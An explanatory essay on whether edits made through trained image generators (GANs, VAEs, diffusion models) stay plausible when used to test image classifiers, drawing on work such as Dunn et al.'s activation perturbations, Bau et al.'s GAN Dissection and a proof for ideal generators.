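# Do edits made by a trained image generator stay plausible, or can they turn one part of an object into another?

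## What is a semantic perturbation, and what does it mean to stay on the natural-image manifold?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture's pixel values, computes a confidence score for every possible label of what the picture shows, and returns the label with the highest score. To find out how far they can rely on a classifier, engineers test it on pictures from outside its training data. Labelled photographs are expensive, so they often make new test pictures by altering old ones. Some now do this with a generator, a second neural network that has learned from real photographs to produce new pictures. People who test classifiers this way often say that the altered pictures stay plausible, so that an eye may change its colour or width but will not become a nose. Whether that is true depends on what a generator learns and on what "plausible"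 means, since the word covers several different things.

### Changing pixels and changing features

Some image classifiers answer yes-or-no questions about faces. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, tested one that scores every face on 40 attributes, including "Smiling" and "Eyeglasses". If an engineer tests such a classifier on a photograph of a woman who faces the camera and smiles, "smiling" is the right answer. To make a second test from that photograph, the engineer needs an altered version for which she still knows the right answer without asking anybody. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as the oracle problem. The oracle is whatever assigns the correct label to each image, and a test fails when the classifier's top label differs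 from the oracle's. Nobody has the oracle as a program, since anyone who did would not need to train a classifier.

The standard way to avoid the problem is to use a pixel perturbation. The engineer adds a change p to the image x, with one number for each pixel value, and keeps p so small that the picture looks the same. A norm measures the size of the whole change as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Dunn and colleagues give 16/255 as a typical limit on it, so no value changes by more than about 6% of its range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is 3. A change this small adds a faint grain to the woman's face. She is still smiling, so the old label still applies. However, the engineer learns only how the classifier handles faint grain.

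A semantic perturbation changes the shape, position, colour or texture of something in the picture, in a way a viewer could name. If the label is whether a woman is smiling, turning her head a little or changing her irises from brown to green should not change the label, even though the pixels change a great deal. In an example from Dunn and colleagues, moving a dog across a lawn keeps the meaning the same but produces a huge pixel distance. In their tests on 1,000 starting images, every semantic perturbation went well past the usual pixel limits. Semantic perturbations therefore need something other than a pixel norm to guarantee that the label stays the same.

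Programmers can write some meaningful changes by hand, such as fog or a rotation. Narrowing a person's eyes is harder to write by hand because the pixels that have to change depend on where the eyes are. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, call such changes context-sensitive. They argue that darkening just the pixels that make a table longer is a far more interesting test than almost any other change of the same size to the same pixels. They used a generator to make such changes.

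### How a generator learns from photographs

A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and estimates whether it came from the training photographs or from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two sources, and adjusts the generator to make the discriminator classify its images as real. After training, only the generator runs when someone makes an image (*Image Generation Models*, 2026), so by default nothing checks the individual result.

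A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each photograph into a short list of numbers (the means and variances of a normal distribution), and a decoder, which rebuilds the photograph from a sample of that distribution. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) explains that training minimizes the reconstruction error together with the divergence between the encoder's distributions and a standard normal one. Because of the divergence term, the decoder can later serve as the generator and should produce a new picture from numbers drawn at random from the standard normal distribution.

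Diffusion models learn to generate images by reversing a process that adds noise. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a photograph step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps, which the tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the reverse process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Many current systems do this on a compressed version of the image and decode the result at the end. Flow matching, which *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) puts in the same family, learns straighter paths from noise to image.

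The random numbers that go into a generator are its latent code, and the simple distribution they are drawn from is the prior. The GAN in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016) turns 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, into a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a GAN can cover all of pixel space only if its code has at least as many dimensions as the image, so a generator like Zhu's cannot produce most pixel arrays, however it is trained. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts from noise as large as the image, so it has no such limit, and only training keeps its output near photographs.

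To edit the woman's face, a tester finds a latent code that reproduces her photograph and shifts that code slightly. If the face was generated, its code is already known. An activation perturbation instead adds the change to the values inside the generator's layers. Dunn and colleagues used this method in both papers. In their 2020 experiments, changes to early layers altered coarse features such as the shape of a building, and changes to late layers altered fine ones such as the texture of a brick. Testers usually choose the change by adversarial search, an optimisation that looks for an edit that makes the classifier fail.

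### The natural-image manifold

*Recomposed realities* (2025) cites a broad definition of a natural image as any photograph of any scene, taken with a regular camera. Even under this definition, natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays. Random pixel values produce static, and one could sample them for a very long time without getting a face. Slightly dimming the light in the photograph of the woman or turning her head by a degree still gives a possible photograph, but there are only a limited number of independent ways to make such changes. A manifold is a set that looks, close up, like flat space of some fixed dimension, as the surface of the Earth looks flat to someone standing on it. The natural-image manifold is the thin set of arrays that could be photographs of real scenes.

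Nobody knows exactly how many dimensions the natural-image manifold has. A standard teaching example has 698 pictures of one sculpted face, each with 4,096 grey values. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the dimension should be three. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on these pictures and got answers from 3.5 to 25.7. For real photographs, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated between 9 and 26 dimensions for a set of celebrity faces, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, where each picture has 150,528 values. These estimates are too uncertain to rely on any single figure, but they would have to be enormously wrong for ImageNet's true dimension to be close to 150,528.

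The word "manifold" suggests a neater structure than natural images have. Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) treats the low dimension as an "empirical and conjectural premise" and adds that real images lie near such a set, not exactly on it. *Back to Basics* (2025) likewise assumes that clean images lie close to the manifold and noise lies away from it. There may also be several manifolds rather than one. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all its probability, and *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports that common image datasets have supports made up of several disconnected pieces, roughly one per class, with dimensions that mostly differ between classes.

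Zhu and colleagues used this geometry to constrain photo editing. They argued that in ordinary photo editors, any clumsy edit makes a picture "fall off" the manifold. Nobody can write down the ideal manifold, so they used the set of all images their GAN could produce instead. Given a photograph of a shoe, their program finds the latent code that produces the closest image it can. The user then paints or drags, and the program searches for a new code that fits the brush strokes without moving far from the old one. Every candidate is an output of the generator, so the edit cannot leave the learned set. The program then measures how shape and colour changed between the two generated shoes and applies those changes to the original photograph.

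The last step was necessary because the generated shoes did not look good enough. The researchers asked crowd workers whether pictures looked realistic. Real photographs got 91.5% of the votes and unedited GAN output got 14.3%. Finished edits got 48.7% if they changed only shape, and 25.9% if they changed shape and colour. That GAN is ten years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current generators. Still, all of the GAN's pictures lay on the learned manifold, and most people did not take them for photographs. The finished edits are warped photographs, so they need not lie on that manifold.

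### Three sets that are easy to confuse

"On the manifold" can mean belonging to any of three sets. Natural images are all possible photographs. The training distribution is what one collection contains, and in what proportions. For example, Zhu's shoe dataset contained 50,000 product pictures from an online shop, roughly centred and mostly facing left. The generator's range is every image it can produce from a latent code.

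A generator may be unable to produce some natural images and able to produce some unnatural ones. A photograph of the woman with a hand over one eye is a natural image, but a collection of posed portraits may have hardly any like it, and a generator that learned from that collection may have no code for it. The same generator may have a code for a face with two pupils in one eye, which is neither a natural image nor like the portraits it learned from. Zhu and colleagues measured part of this mismatch. Their shoe generator reproduced real shoes with an average error of 0.140 and real handbags with an average error of 0.398, although photographs of both are natural images.

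So an edit to the latent code stays in the generator's range by definition, but we need separate evidence that it also stays among natural images. An activation perturbation may leave even the generator's range, because there may be no latent code that produces the resulting image.

### Plausible, realistic, valid, and still the same class

An edited picture can go wrong in four ways, and each of them can happen without the other three.

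| Property | What it requires | A picture that lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The parts have the kind, number and arrangement that real objects of the class have | The smiling woman, in photographic detail, with a nose where her left eye should be |
| Realism | The picture looks like a photograph | The same woman as a cartoon, still smiling |
| Validity | A person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain | A sharp photograph of a car, as input to a face classifier |
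| Label preservation | The edited picture still belongs to the class of the picture it came from | A handwritten 5 that an edit has turned into a perfect 3 |

The car is not quite a fair example, because nobody made it by editing a face. People can't confirm that an edited picture kept its label if they can't label it at all, so Riccio and Tonella count label preservation only among valid pictures. A 5 becoming a 3 is a common accident. When they examined Sinvad, a testing tool that alters the latent code, on photographs of house numbers, people found 90% of its pictures valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit.

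Researchers define "valid" differently. *XMutant* (2025) calls a picture valid if people see a digit in it, and label-preserving if they see the intended digit. In *DILLEMA* (2025), "valid" means that the label was preserved. Annotators in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) judged only whether an image was a valid example of its class, which merges the two criteria. Validity rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

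Researchers also disagree about whether test images need to be realistic. Weissl and colleagues hold that cartoon-like pictures are arguably not valid tests, even when the object is recognisable. Dunn and colleagues wrote in 2021 that realism is unnecessary as long as the class is recognisable. They argued that if a classifier correctly labels an unrealistic palace but switches to "castle" when clouds appear, something is wrong with how it decides. Both positions make sense for different purposes. The palace exposes a flaw in the classifier, but it is little help in estimating how often the classifier will fail on photographs.

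None of these questions is about whether a face has two eyes. A person rating realism would presumably give the woman with the extra nose a low score, but blurry skin could lead to the same score.

This matters for testing because a classifier labels any input, valid or not. Riccio and Tonella point out that an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. They also ran Sinvad on ImageNet and showed each of the 20 resulting pictures to two people. The two agreed on only ten of the pictures, and judged four of those ten invalid; one looked like "an incoherent patch of disparate elements". Such a patch has no correct label, so an engineer who counts it as a fault when the classifier calls it a teddy bear makes the classifier look worse than it is. The woman with a nose in place of an eye is a harder case. She is smiling, so the label "not smiling" is wrong, but a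 camera is unlikely to record such a face.

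## Why would a generator trained on real images not turn an eye into a nose?

The case for plausible edits is that a generator learns from photographs how faces vary, so a small shift in its internal values should change only what varies between photographs. Eyes in photographs differ in colour, width and direction of gaze, but no ordinary photograph shows a nose where an eye should be. So a small shift may turn the smiling woman's eye from brown to green but should not turn it into a nose.

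Dunn and colleagues designed their 2021 testing method to learn how a classifier responds to "features that vary naturally in the training data". They reasoned, roughly, that their edits would preserve an image's meaning because the edits are sensitive to context. GAN training gives some reason to expect this. If the generator sometimes put a nose in an eye socket, the discriminator could easily learn to reject those faces, since no training photograph looks like them. Training would then adjust the generator to stop making them.

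The claim is about how the parts of a face are arranged, not about individual pixels. Suppose an edit moves the woman's whole face up and to one side. Some pixels that used to show her eye may now show her nose, but the face is still plausible because it has two eyes above one nose. The pixel distance would be huge, as with the dog on the lawn. Pasting a second nose over one of her eyes would change far fewer pixels but make the face implausible, so we can't judge whether an edit is plausible by the size of the pixel change.

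### Searching only among a model's outputs

Some researchers have applied this argument by searching over only a few meaningful settings. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) looked for altered faces that a gender classifier would get wrong. One of their tools was a Fader Network, which encodes a face and then passes the result to a decoder along with a list of attribute values, such as a number for eyeglasses. During training, another network learns to predict the attributes from the encoded face, while the encoder learns to leave out the information that would make this possible. Whether the decoder draws glasses therefore depends on the eyeglasses number. The attack adjusts that number until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

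Joshi and colleagues require such a model to reproduce the parts of the image that should stay the same, and to change each attribute independently while disturbing those parts as little as possible. They argue that the images it can produce approximate the manifold of meaningful changes to the original photograph. As in Zhu's photo editor, the search then stays within the learned set no matter how hard it is pushed. If the only adjustable number controls eyeglasses, no setting is supposed to replace an eye.

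This protection works only as far as the two properties hold, and Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody can separate attributes perfectly in practice. It also has a drawback, because their attacks became more effective when the search could vary more attributes. A tester who wants to find many faults therefore has a reason to let edits change more of them at once.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, used a similar idea to train classifiers that cope with weather and lighting. Their model G takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ and returns a changed image G(x, δ). If x is a street sign in sunshine, different values of δ should give the same sign with a dusting of snow or in a blizzard. They call the set of all these results the learned image manifold of x:

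B(x) = { G(x, δ) : δ ∈ Δ }

Δ is the set of allowed values of δ. For the models in the gallery of examples, δ had eight entries, each between 0 and 1.

Every output of G lies on the manifold B(x) by definition, so being on the manifold does not guarantee that the snow looks like snow. Robey and colleagues state a separate condition for that, which is that if we feed G random sunny pictures and random values of δ, the distribution of its outputs should ideally match the distribution of real snowy pictures. They say only that a model should approximately satisfy this condition.

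Even an exact match between the distributions of generated and real pictures would not guarantee that a sign keeps its meaning. Suppose stop signs and yield signs are equally common and photographed in similar ways. A model that turned every sunny stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every sunny yield sign into a snowy stop sign, would produce plausible pictures in exactly the right distribution, but every picture would have the wrong label. Robey and colleagues rely on the design of their network to prevent this. Its encoder separates what a picture shows from the conditions in which it was taken, and only the conditions are supposed to change.

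### How Dunn's method edits a picture

The latent code is a more general setting than a list of attributes. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, the first version of their paper on context-sensitive changes, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which moving the code along a straight line zoomed, shifted or rotated the object. They thought that editing the code alone mainly changed such global features, so their method also perturbs activations.

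A generator is a chain of layers. The code z goes into the first layer, the first layer's output goes into the second, and so on until the last layer produces the image. In symbols, g = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁. Dunn and colleagues add a perturbation pᵢ to the output of each layer gᵢ before passing it on:

gᵢ′(a) = gᵢ(a) + σᵢ ⊙ pᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, and σᵢ holds the standard deviation of each value in that layer, measured beforehand. This scaling is necessary because the values vary over different ranges. If one usually runs from −1 to 1 and another from −0.1 to 0.1, adding 0.5 changes the first moderately but takes the second far outside its usual range.

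The main experiments used BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that takes a class label along with the code. In one example, the generated image was a volcano and the goal was to make the classifier label it "goldfish". The program subtracts the classifier's score for "goldfish" from its highest score for any label, so the difference is zero once "goldfish" has the top score. Every step from the perturbations through the generator to the classifier's scores is differentiable, so the program can compute how to adjust all the perturbations at once to shrink the difference.

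If the perturbations could be any size, the search might turn the volcano into a goldfish. Dunn and colleagues therefore join all the perturbations into one long list and limit its ℓ2 norm. The limit starts at 1. After each step, the program multiplies it by 1.03 and adds 0.1, so it reaches about 16 after 50 steps and about 80 after 100. The search stops when the classifier returns the target label, which typically took on the order of a hundred steps and a minute on one graphics processor. Because the limit grows gradually, the program tries small edits before large ones. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit, and a faster increase would find errors sooner but make bigger changes.

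The classifier labelled a volcano as a goldfish after the edits darkened the sky, added erupting lava, slightly flattened the slope and put a new rocky outcrop in the foreground. In another example, it labelled a Pomeranian as an "American lobster" after the search changed the colour of the dog's fur and dulled the glints in its eyes and nose. These are the kinds of change we would expect from the argument, though the researchers selected these examples to show the range of possible edits. They assumed that small edits would not change the correct label, and had people check the results.

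In 2021 Dunn and colleagues edited only the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers, because they wanted changes that people could recognise. They also tested whether their search would find a weakness they had planted. They trained a classifier on pictures of castles and palaces, labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, then generated 200 tests for it. The search used only the classifier's scores and had no information about skies, yet the sky visibly clouded over in 67% of the tests that started from a palace and visibly cleared in 73% of those that started from a castle.

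I would not expect this from edits that scrambled the picture at random, so it is good evidence that small activation perturbations tend to follow the ways in which photographs vary.<br>

The researchers judged the skies themselves, however, and they acknowledge some subjectivity. The experiment also looked at a feature that varies freely, since palaces stand under all sorts of skies. It did not test whether edits respect fixed features, such as the number of noses on a face.

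### Why early layers change large features and late layers small ones

Dunn and colleagues also applied their method to faces, using a generator called a Progressive GAN, whose layout shows why the choice of layer matters. Its early layers work on a grid of 4 by 4 positions, with 512 numbers at each position. The next stage doubles each side of the grid to make it 8 by 8, and later stages keep doubling until it is 512 by 512. By then each position has 32 numbers, which the generator turns into the red, green and blue values of one pixel.

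One position on the 4 by 4 grid corresponds to a block of 128 by 128 pixels in the finished picture, which is big enough to hold a whole eye. Each later layer also combines neighbouring positions, so a change to one position on the grid spreads beyond that block. A change just before the final step affects a single pixel. Moving an eye at that point would take coordinated changes to thousands of positions, which is hard when the total size of the changes is tightly limited. Altering the texture of the skin takes a much smaller total change.

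Later layers also adjust to early edits. If a change on a coarse grid widens the woman's eye, the later layers draw the lid, lashes and reflections to fit the wider eye. This makes the edit context-sensitive without anyone having to tell the program which pixels belong to the eyelid. However, the later layers can only fill in the coarse layout they receive, so this doesn't explain why the layout itself should stay sensible.

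*Aesthetics and neural network image representations* (2021) describes the same direction of flow in BigGAN, from global features near the input to pixels at the output. In one experiment, a change to the network's weights disrupted only a deep, semantic part of the generator. In most of the resulting images, the dominant features of the original object remained but were made of different ingredients. This fits the idea that a generator handles what things are made of separately from how they look overall, although changing the weights is more drastic than adding to the activations.

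Dunn and colleagues found further evidence that different layers control different features when they compared a standard classifier with two versions trained against pixel perturbations. When they edited only BigGAN's last six layers, fooling the standard classifier took an average perturbation size of 7.4, while fooling the other two took 141 and 102. When they edited only the first six layers, the standard classifier was the hardest to fool, at 89, compared with 33 and 29 for the other two. If all layers controlled the same features, the classifiers that resisted edits to the late layers should also have resisted edits to the early ones.

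### A proof for the ideal case

So far the argument has been informal. For a perfect generator, we can prove a version of it.

Suppose the latent code z is a list of m numbers drawn from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose also that the generator g is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the code makes only a small change to the image. Finally, suppose g reproduces the data distribution exactly, so that for any set of images, the probability that g produces an image in the set equals the set's probability under the data distribution.

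Let S be the support of the data distribution, the smallest closed set that holds all its probability. The claim is that g(z) is in S for every code z.

Assume the opposite, that some code z₀ produces an image outside S.

1. Let U be the set of all images outside S. Since S is closed, U is open, which means that around any image in U there is a small region that also lies entirely in U. Since S holds all the probability, U has probability zero under the data distribution.
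2. Let V be the set of all codes that g turns into images in U. Since g is continuous and U is open, V is open too. It contains z₀, so it also contains a small ball of codes around z₀.
3. A Gaussian gives positive probability to every ball, however small and however far from the centre. So V has positive probability.
4. The probability that g produces an image in U is the probability of V, which is positive. But g reproduces the data distribution exactly, so this probability must be zero. This is a contradiction, and therefore no such code z₀ exists.

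If one code gave the woman a nose in place of an eye, codes very close to it would give almost the same picture. Together those codes have positive probability, so if we kept drawing codes at random, we would eventually get such a face. If such faces, and all pictures sufficiently like them, have probability zero in the data distribution, then the generator doesn't match the data.

Continuity and an exact fit together rule out bad codes entirely, so even an adversarial search can't find one. Without continuity, an exact fit would show only that the bad codes have a total probability of zero. Random draws would almost surely never hit one, but an adversarial search doesn't draw at random and could still find one.

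The proof also holds for edits of any size, so the result stays in the support however far the tester moves the code. But after a large edit the image may well show a different person who isn't smiling, so she still needs to limit the edit's size if she wants to keep the label.

### What the proof assumes

Exact fit is the most demanding assumption, and even a good generator may not satisfy it. The proof still works if the generator gives zero probability to every open set of images that has zero probability under the data distribution. A generator can meet this weaker condition while leaving out many real pictures. For instance, Dunn and colleagues suspected that BigGAN was unlikely to produce lemons surrounded by leaves. Such omissions limit which tests the generator can make, but they don't cause it to produce absurd images.

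The proof also covers only edits to the latent code, not activation perturbations that leave the generator's range. Dunn and colleagues noticed a simple case of this in their experiments on handwritten digits. Some layers in that generator end with a step that replaces every negative number with zero. A perturbation added after this step could make some values negative, and the following layers had never received negative values there in training. Dunn and colleagues warned that the resulting images might not be plausible, so they added the perturbation before the step. The step then removes the negative values, but the remaining combination of values may still be one that no code could produce.

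*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) still distinguishes edits to the latent code from edits at an intermediate layer. It treats noise on the latent code as producing "a continuous variation along the generator manifold". At the intermediate layer, it flips the values that stand for chosen concepts.

The last assumption is that the support contains only plausible images. The proof shows that outputs stay among the kinds of picture the data distribution contains, whether or not those are plausible. If a small share of the pictures in a face collection were composites with a nose pasted over an eye, a perfect generator would produce those too. Even rare images belong to the support, because it includes everything with positive probability in its neighbourhood, however small that probability is.

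### What researchers have proved about trained models

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proved results that do not need a perfect fit. They start from pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and a changed version of it. One of their datasets has about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lighting conditions. From such pairs they train a generator g that takes a picture x and a code z and returns a changed picture. The learned perturbation set of x contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain size:

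S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Wong and Kolter point out that a learned set lacks the mathematical rigour of a pixel norm, so they define two properties to measure its quality. The "necessary subset" property requires that for a real changed picture, the set contains a picture within a small distance δ of it. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires that the model give the real changed picture at least a certain likelihood, on average, over codes drawn at random from the allowed range.

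They then prove that a conditional VAE, a VAE that also takes the original picture as input, has both properties to a degree that depends on how well training went. The distance δ in the first property shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error and the divergence term approach their theoretical minimum, though they note that real VAEs may never reach this limit. In the lighting experiment, the closest picture in the set differed from the real one by an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.049 for a randomly drawn picture.

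Both properties concern whether the set covers real changes, and neither requires every picture in the set to be realistic. A set that contained every possible pixel array would satisfy the necessary subset property perfectly, even though it would include faces with a nose in place of an eye. The sufficient likelihood property is harder to satisfy this way, because a model that spreads its probability over all pixel arrays gives very little to any real picture. But that property is an average, so it would barely change if one code in a million put a nose in place of the woman's eye. A tester who drew a few thousand codes at random would probably never see that face, though an adversarial search could still find it if it happened to fool the classifier.

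## What happens when an object is forced into the wrong place in a generated image?

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether a generator would draw church doors in absurd places. They looked for the values inside the generator that cause doors, raised those values in places they chose, and checked whether a door appeared. If generators learn which arrangements are possible, a door should appear in a church wall but not in the sky.

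### Finding the values that cause doors

The generator, a Progressive GAN like the one Dunn and colleagues used for faces, was trained on photographs of church exteriors and produces pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Bau and colleagues edited the output of its fourth layer, an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel block in the finished picture. Bau and colleagues call each of the 512 channels a unit, so a unit has 64 values, one per position.

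They first looked for units that are active where there are doors. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the kind of thing it shows, marks the doors in a generated church. The program then enlarges a unit's map to the size of the picture, keeps the region where its values exceed a threshold, and compares the two regions over many pictures:

overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

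If a unit's active region and the doors each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. A score this high counts as a good match. A unit that matched tables in a dining-room generator scored 0.34.

A high score doesn't prove that a unit causes doors, since it might draw the steps in front of them. Bau and colleagues therefore switched units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to their average value at places where the generator draws doors. The causal effect of a set of units is the difference in door pixels:

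effect = average door pixels with the units on − average door pixels with the units off

There are too many sets of 20 units to try them all, so the program gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1, starting from its overlap score. It then adjusts the weights to increase the effect, with a penalty that keeps them small. The 20 units with the largest weights become the door units.

### Where doors appeared

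When Bau and colleagues switched on the door units at one position on a building, a door often appeared, and its size, orientation and material suited that building. They set the units to the same values every time, so the differences between the doors must have come from the surroundings. Places with windows or bricks worked well, but the researchers could not produce a door in the sky or on trees.

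Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They generated 10,000 churches and switched on 20 door units at each position of the grid, for a total of 640,000 trials, and the segmentation network counted the new door pixels. This time they chose the units by overlap score alone and set each one to a level it normally exceeds only 1% of the time. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially over an existing window, and "nearly impossible" to add to trees or the sky. They concluded that the GAN has learned a structure that "prevents it from rendering nonsensical output".

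That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result, because an average close to zero does not rule out exceptions at rare sky positions, which an adversarial search could find.

In 2018 Bau and colleagues also tried to remove objects by switching off 20 units. This erased most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only made the tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers suggested that an object is hard to remove when the training pictures nearly always contain it. Noses and eyes should be very hard to remove from generated faces if the same explanation applies.

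### Why no door appears in the sky

Bau and colleagues proposed that later layers can cancel a door that doesn't fit its surroundings. To test this, they switched on the door units at various positions and measured how much each later layer changed, relative to the usual size of its values. The change was small at layer 4, then grew and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the effect was larger for positions on a building than for positions near trees or sky.

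So the network amplifies the same change less when it is made in the wrong place. This is consistent with the later layers cancelling the change, but it doesn't explain how they do it. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, lists that as an open question.

A simpler explanation may be that each trial changes only 20 of the 512 values at a position, so the next layer still receives mostly the values for sky. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) found some support for this in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* when they fed small patches of a layer's output through the rest of the generator without the neighbouring values. Patches from the middle layers usually produced the same object as in the full picture. If an object depends mainly on the values at its own position, replacing all 512 might well put a door in the sky.

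### What the count of doors leaves out

The experiment counted door pixels, so it doesn't show whether the pictures without a new door were plausible. An edit that left a grey smear in the sky would have scored zero, the same as an edit that changed nothing.

The count also depends on the segmentation network, whose average overlap score on objects was only 23.4%. The network was trained on real scenes, so it might miss something like a door in a treetop. Bau and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2018, when distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator caused the network to detect sky and buildings indoors.

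These generators sometimes produce bad pictures even without any edit. Bau and colleagues found 20 units in the fourth layer of one generator that caused visible defects, and switched them off. They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. On pictures where those units were especially active, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, and crowd workers found the repaired picture more realistic 72.4% of the time. An adversarial search that can change any unit could also turn such units up.

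The door test's edits were also milder than those testers make. Each trial changed 20 of the fourth layer's 32,768 values, and nobody searched for the 20 changes most likely to produce something absurd. Dunn's method can change every value in several layers at once.

A failed attempt to force a door into the sky is also weak evidence of what other edits would do. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) switched off a group of units in another church generator, and the image barely changed. When they multiplied the same units' values by five, the trees disappeared and the church got new gables. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) makes a related distinction between the pictures a text-to-image model can produce and the pictures its users manage to get from it.

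### Trees on towers and hats on horses

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues made generators put objects in the wrong place. In one example, a user copies a riding helmet from one generated picture, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks a few more horses' heads. The program then changes one layer of the generator so that it draws hats on horses in all sorts of poses. The training photographs contained no horses with hats, and the original generator didn't draw any.

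The method treats a layer as a memory. At each position the layer receives a list of numbers k and returns v = Wk, where W is its table of weights. To make the input for a horse's head, k\*, return the values for a hat, v\*, while changing other outputs as little as possible, the program uses

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C records how the inputs usually vary together, and the program chooses the column of numbers Λ so that W₁k\* = v\*. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ times the single number k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which tends to be large for inputs that resemble a horse's head and small for others. Real layers have further steps after the multiplication, so the program finds Λ by optimisation, but the edit keeps this form.

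Bau and colleagues used the same method to replace the domes of churches with trees. Across 10,000 pictures, 48.65% of the dome pixels became tree pixels, and trees grew out of towers. When they replaced domes with pointed spires, which real churches have, 92.03% of the dome pixels became spire pixels. The lower figure for trees may mean that the surroundings still limited the change, but the program was also allowed a more flexible change for the spires. Nobody rated the realism of the tree towers, since the researchers meant them to be unrealistic.

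Testers don't normally alter a generator's weights, but the result matters for activation perturbations too. Take one picture of a tree growing from a tower. The altered generator differs from the original in one layer f, so for this picture we can compute the difference in that layer's output:

p = f(k; W₁) − f(k; W₀)

If we add p to the output of the same layer in the original generator, the later layers receive exactly the same values as in the altered one and produce the same picture. So some perturbation of the original generator's activations makes a tree grow from a tower, and the later layers don't cancel it, even though they were trained only on photographs of churches. The perturbation may be larger than a tester would allow, but then the size limit prevents this edit, rather than anything the later layers have learned.

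### Faces without eyes

Nobody appears to have repeated the door count on faces. The closest evidence comes from Broad and colleagues, who edited a face generator called StyleGAN2. They grouped the units in each layer that are active in similar places, without using labels for what any unit draws. On the layers with a 32 by 32 grid, they sorted 512 units into five groups of about a hundred units each on average.

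One of these groups controlled the eyes. When Broad and colleagues switched it off, the generator's later layers adapted to the edit, as they did with the church doors, but the resulting face had skin where the eyes should be.

This seems to conflict with the idea that objects are hard to remove if the training pictures nearly always contain them, since eyes must be at least as common in portraits as chairs are in conference rooms. The size of the edit may explain the difference, because Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units, while Broad and colleagues switched off a whole group.

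Broad and colleagues also made random changes to the earliest layers, which produced portraits with photographic detail but "impossible distortions". We would expect this if later layers fill in whatever coarse layout they receive.

They wanted pictures unlike the training photographs, for use in art, and chose their examples without measuring how often such faces occur. Their work shows that changing activations can produce an absurd face, but it doesn't show that a tester's smaller edits would. It also shows eyes turning into skin, which is a different failure from an eye turning into a nose.

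### How far the latent code can be pushed

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, edited the latent code instead of the activations. They took a generated picture G(z), made a simple edit to its pixels, such as enlarging the middle, and looked for a direction w in which moving the code would have the same effect:

w\* = the w that minimises the average difference between G(z + αw) and edit(G(z), α)

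The number α sets how far to zoom, shift or recolour. Each kind of edit uses one learned direction for all of BigGAN's categories.

Moderate edits worked well. When an edit moved a daisy down, the generator filled the space above it with sky, and when an edit moved it up, the generator filled the space below with grass. Edits could shift an object's typical position from the middle to anywhere between 30% and 70% of the picture's width or height.

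With larger values of α, the picture either stopped changing or stopped looking real. Zooming in would not enlarge a Persian cat beyond a certain size, and zooming out eventually made it look unnatural. The FID rose sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels, and it also rose for zooms of more than a factor of eight in either direction. Given the proof for a perfect generator, the unnatural cats are a sign that BigGAN's fit isn't exact.

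The limits also depended on the object. The same change to the code turned a red sports car blue but left a fire engine red, and it recoloured a jellyfish but not a goldfinch. Jahanian and colleagues suspected this was because sports cars come in many colours, while nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red.

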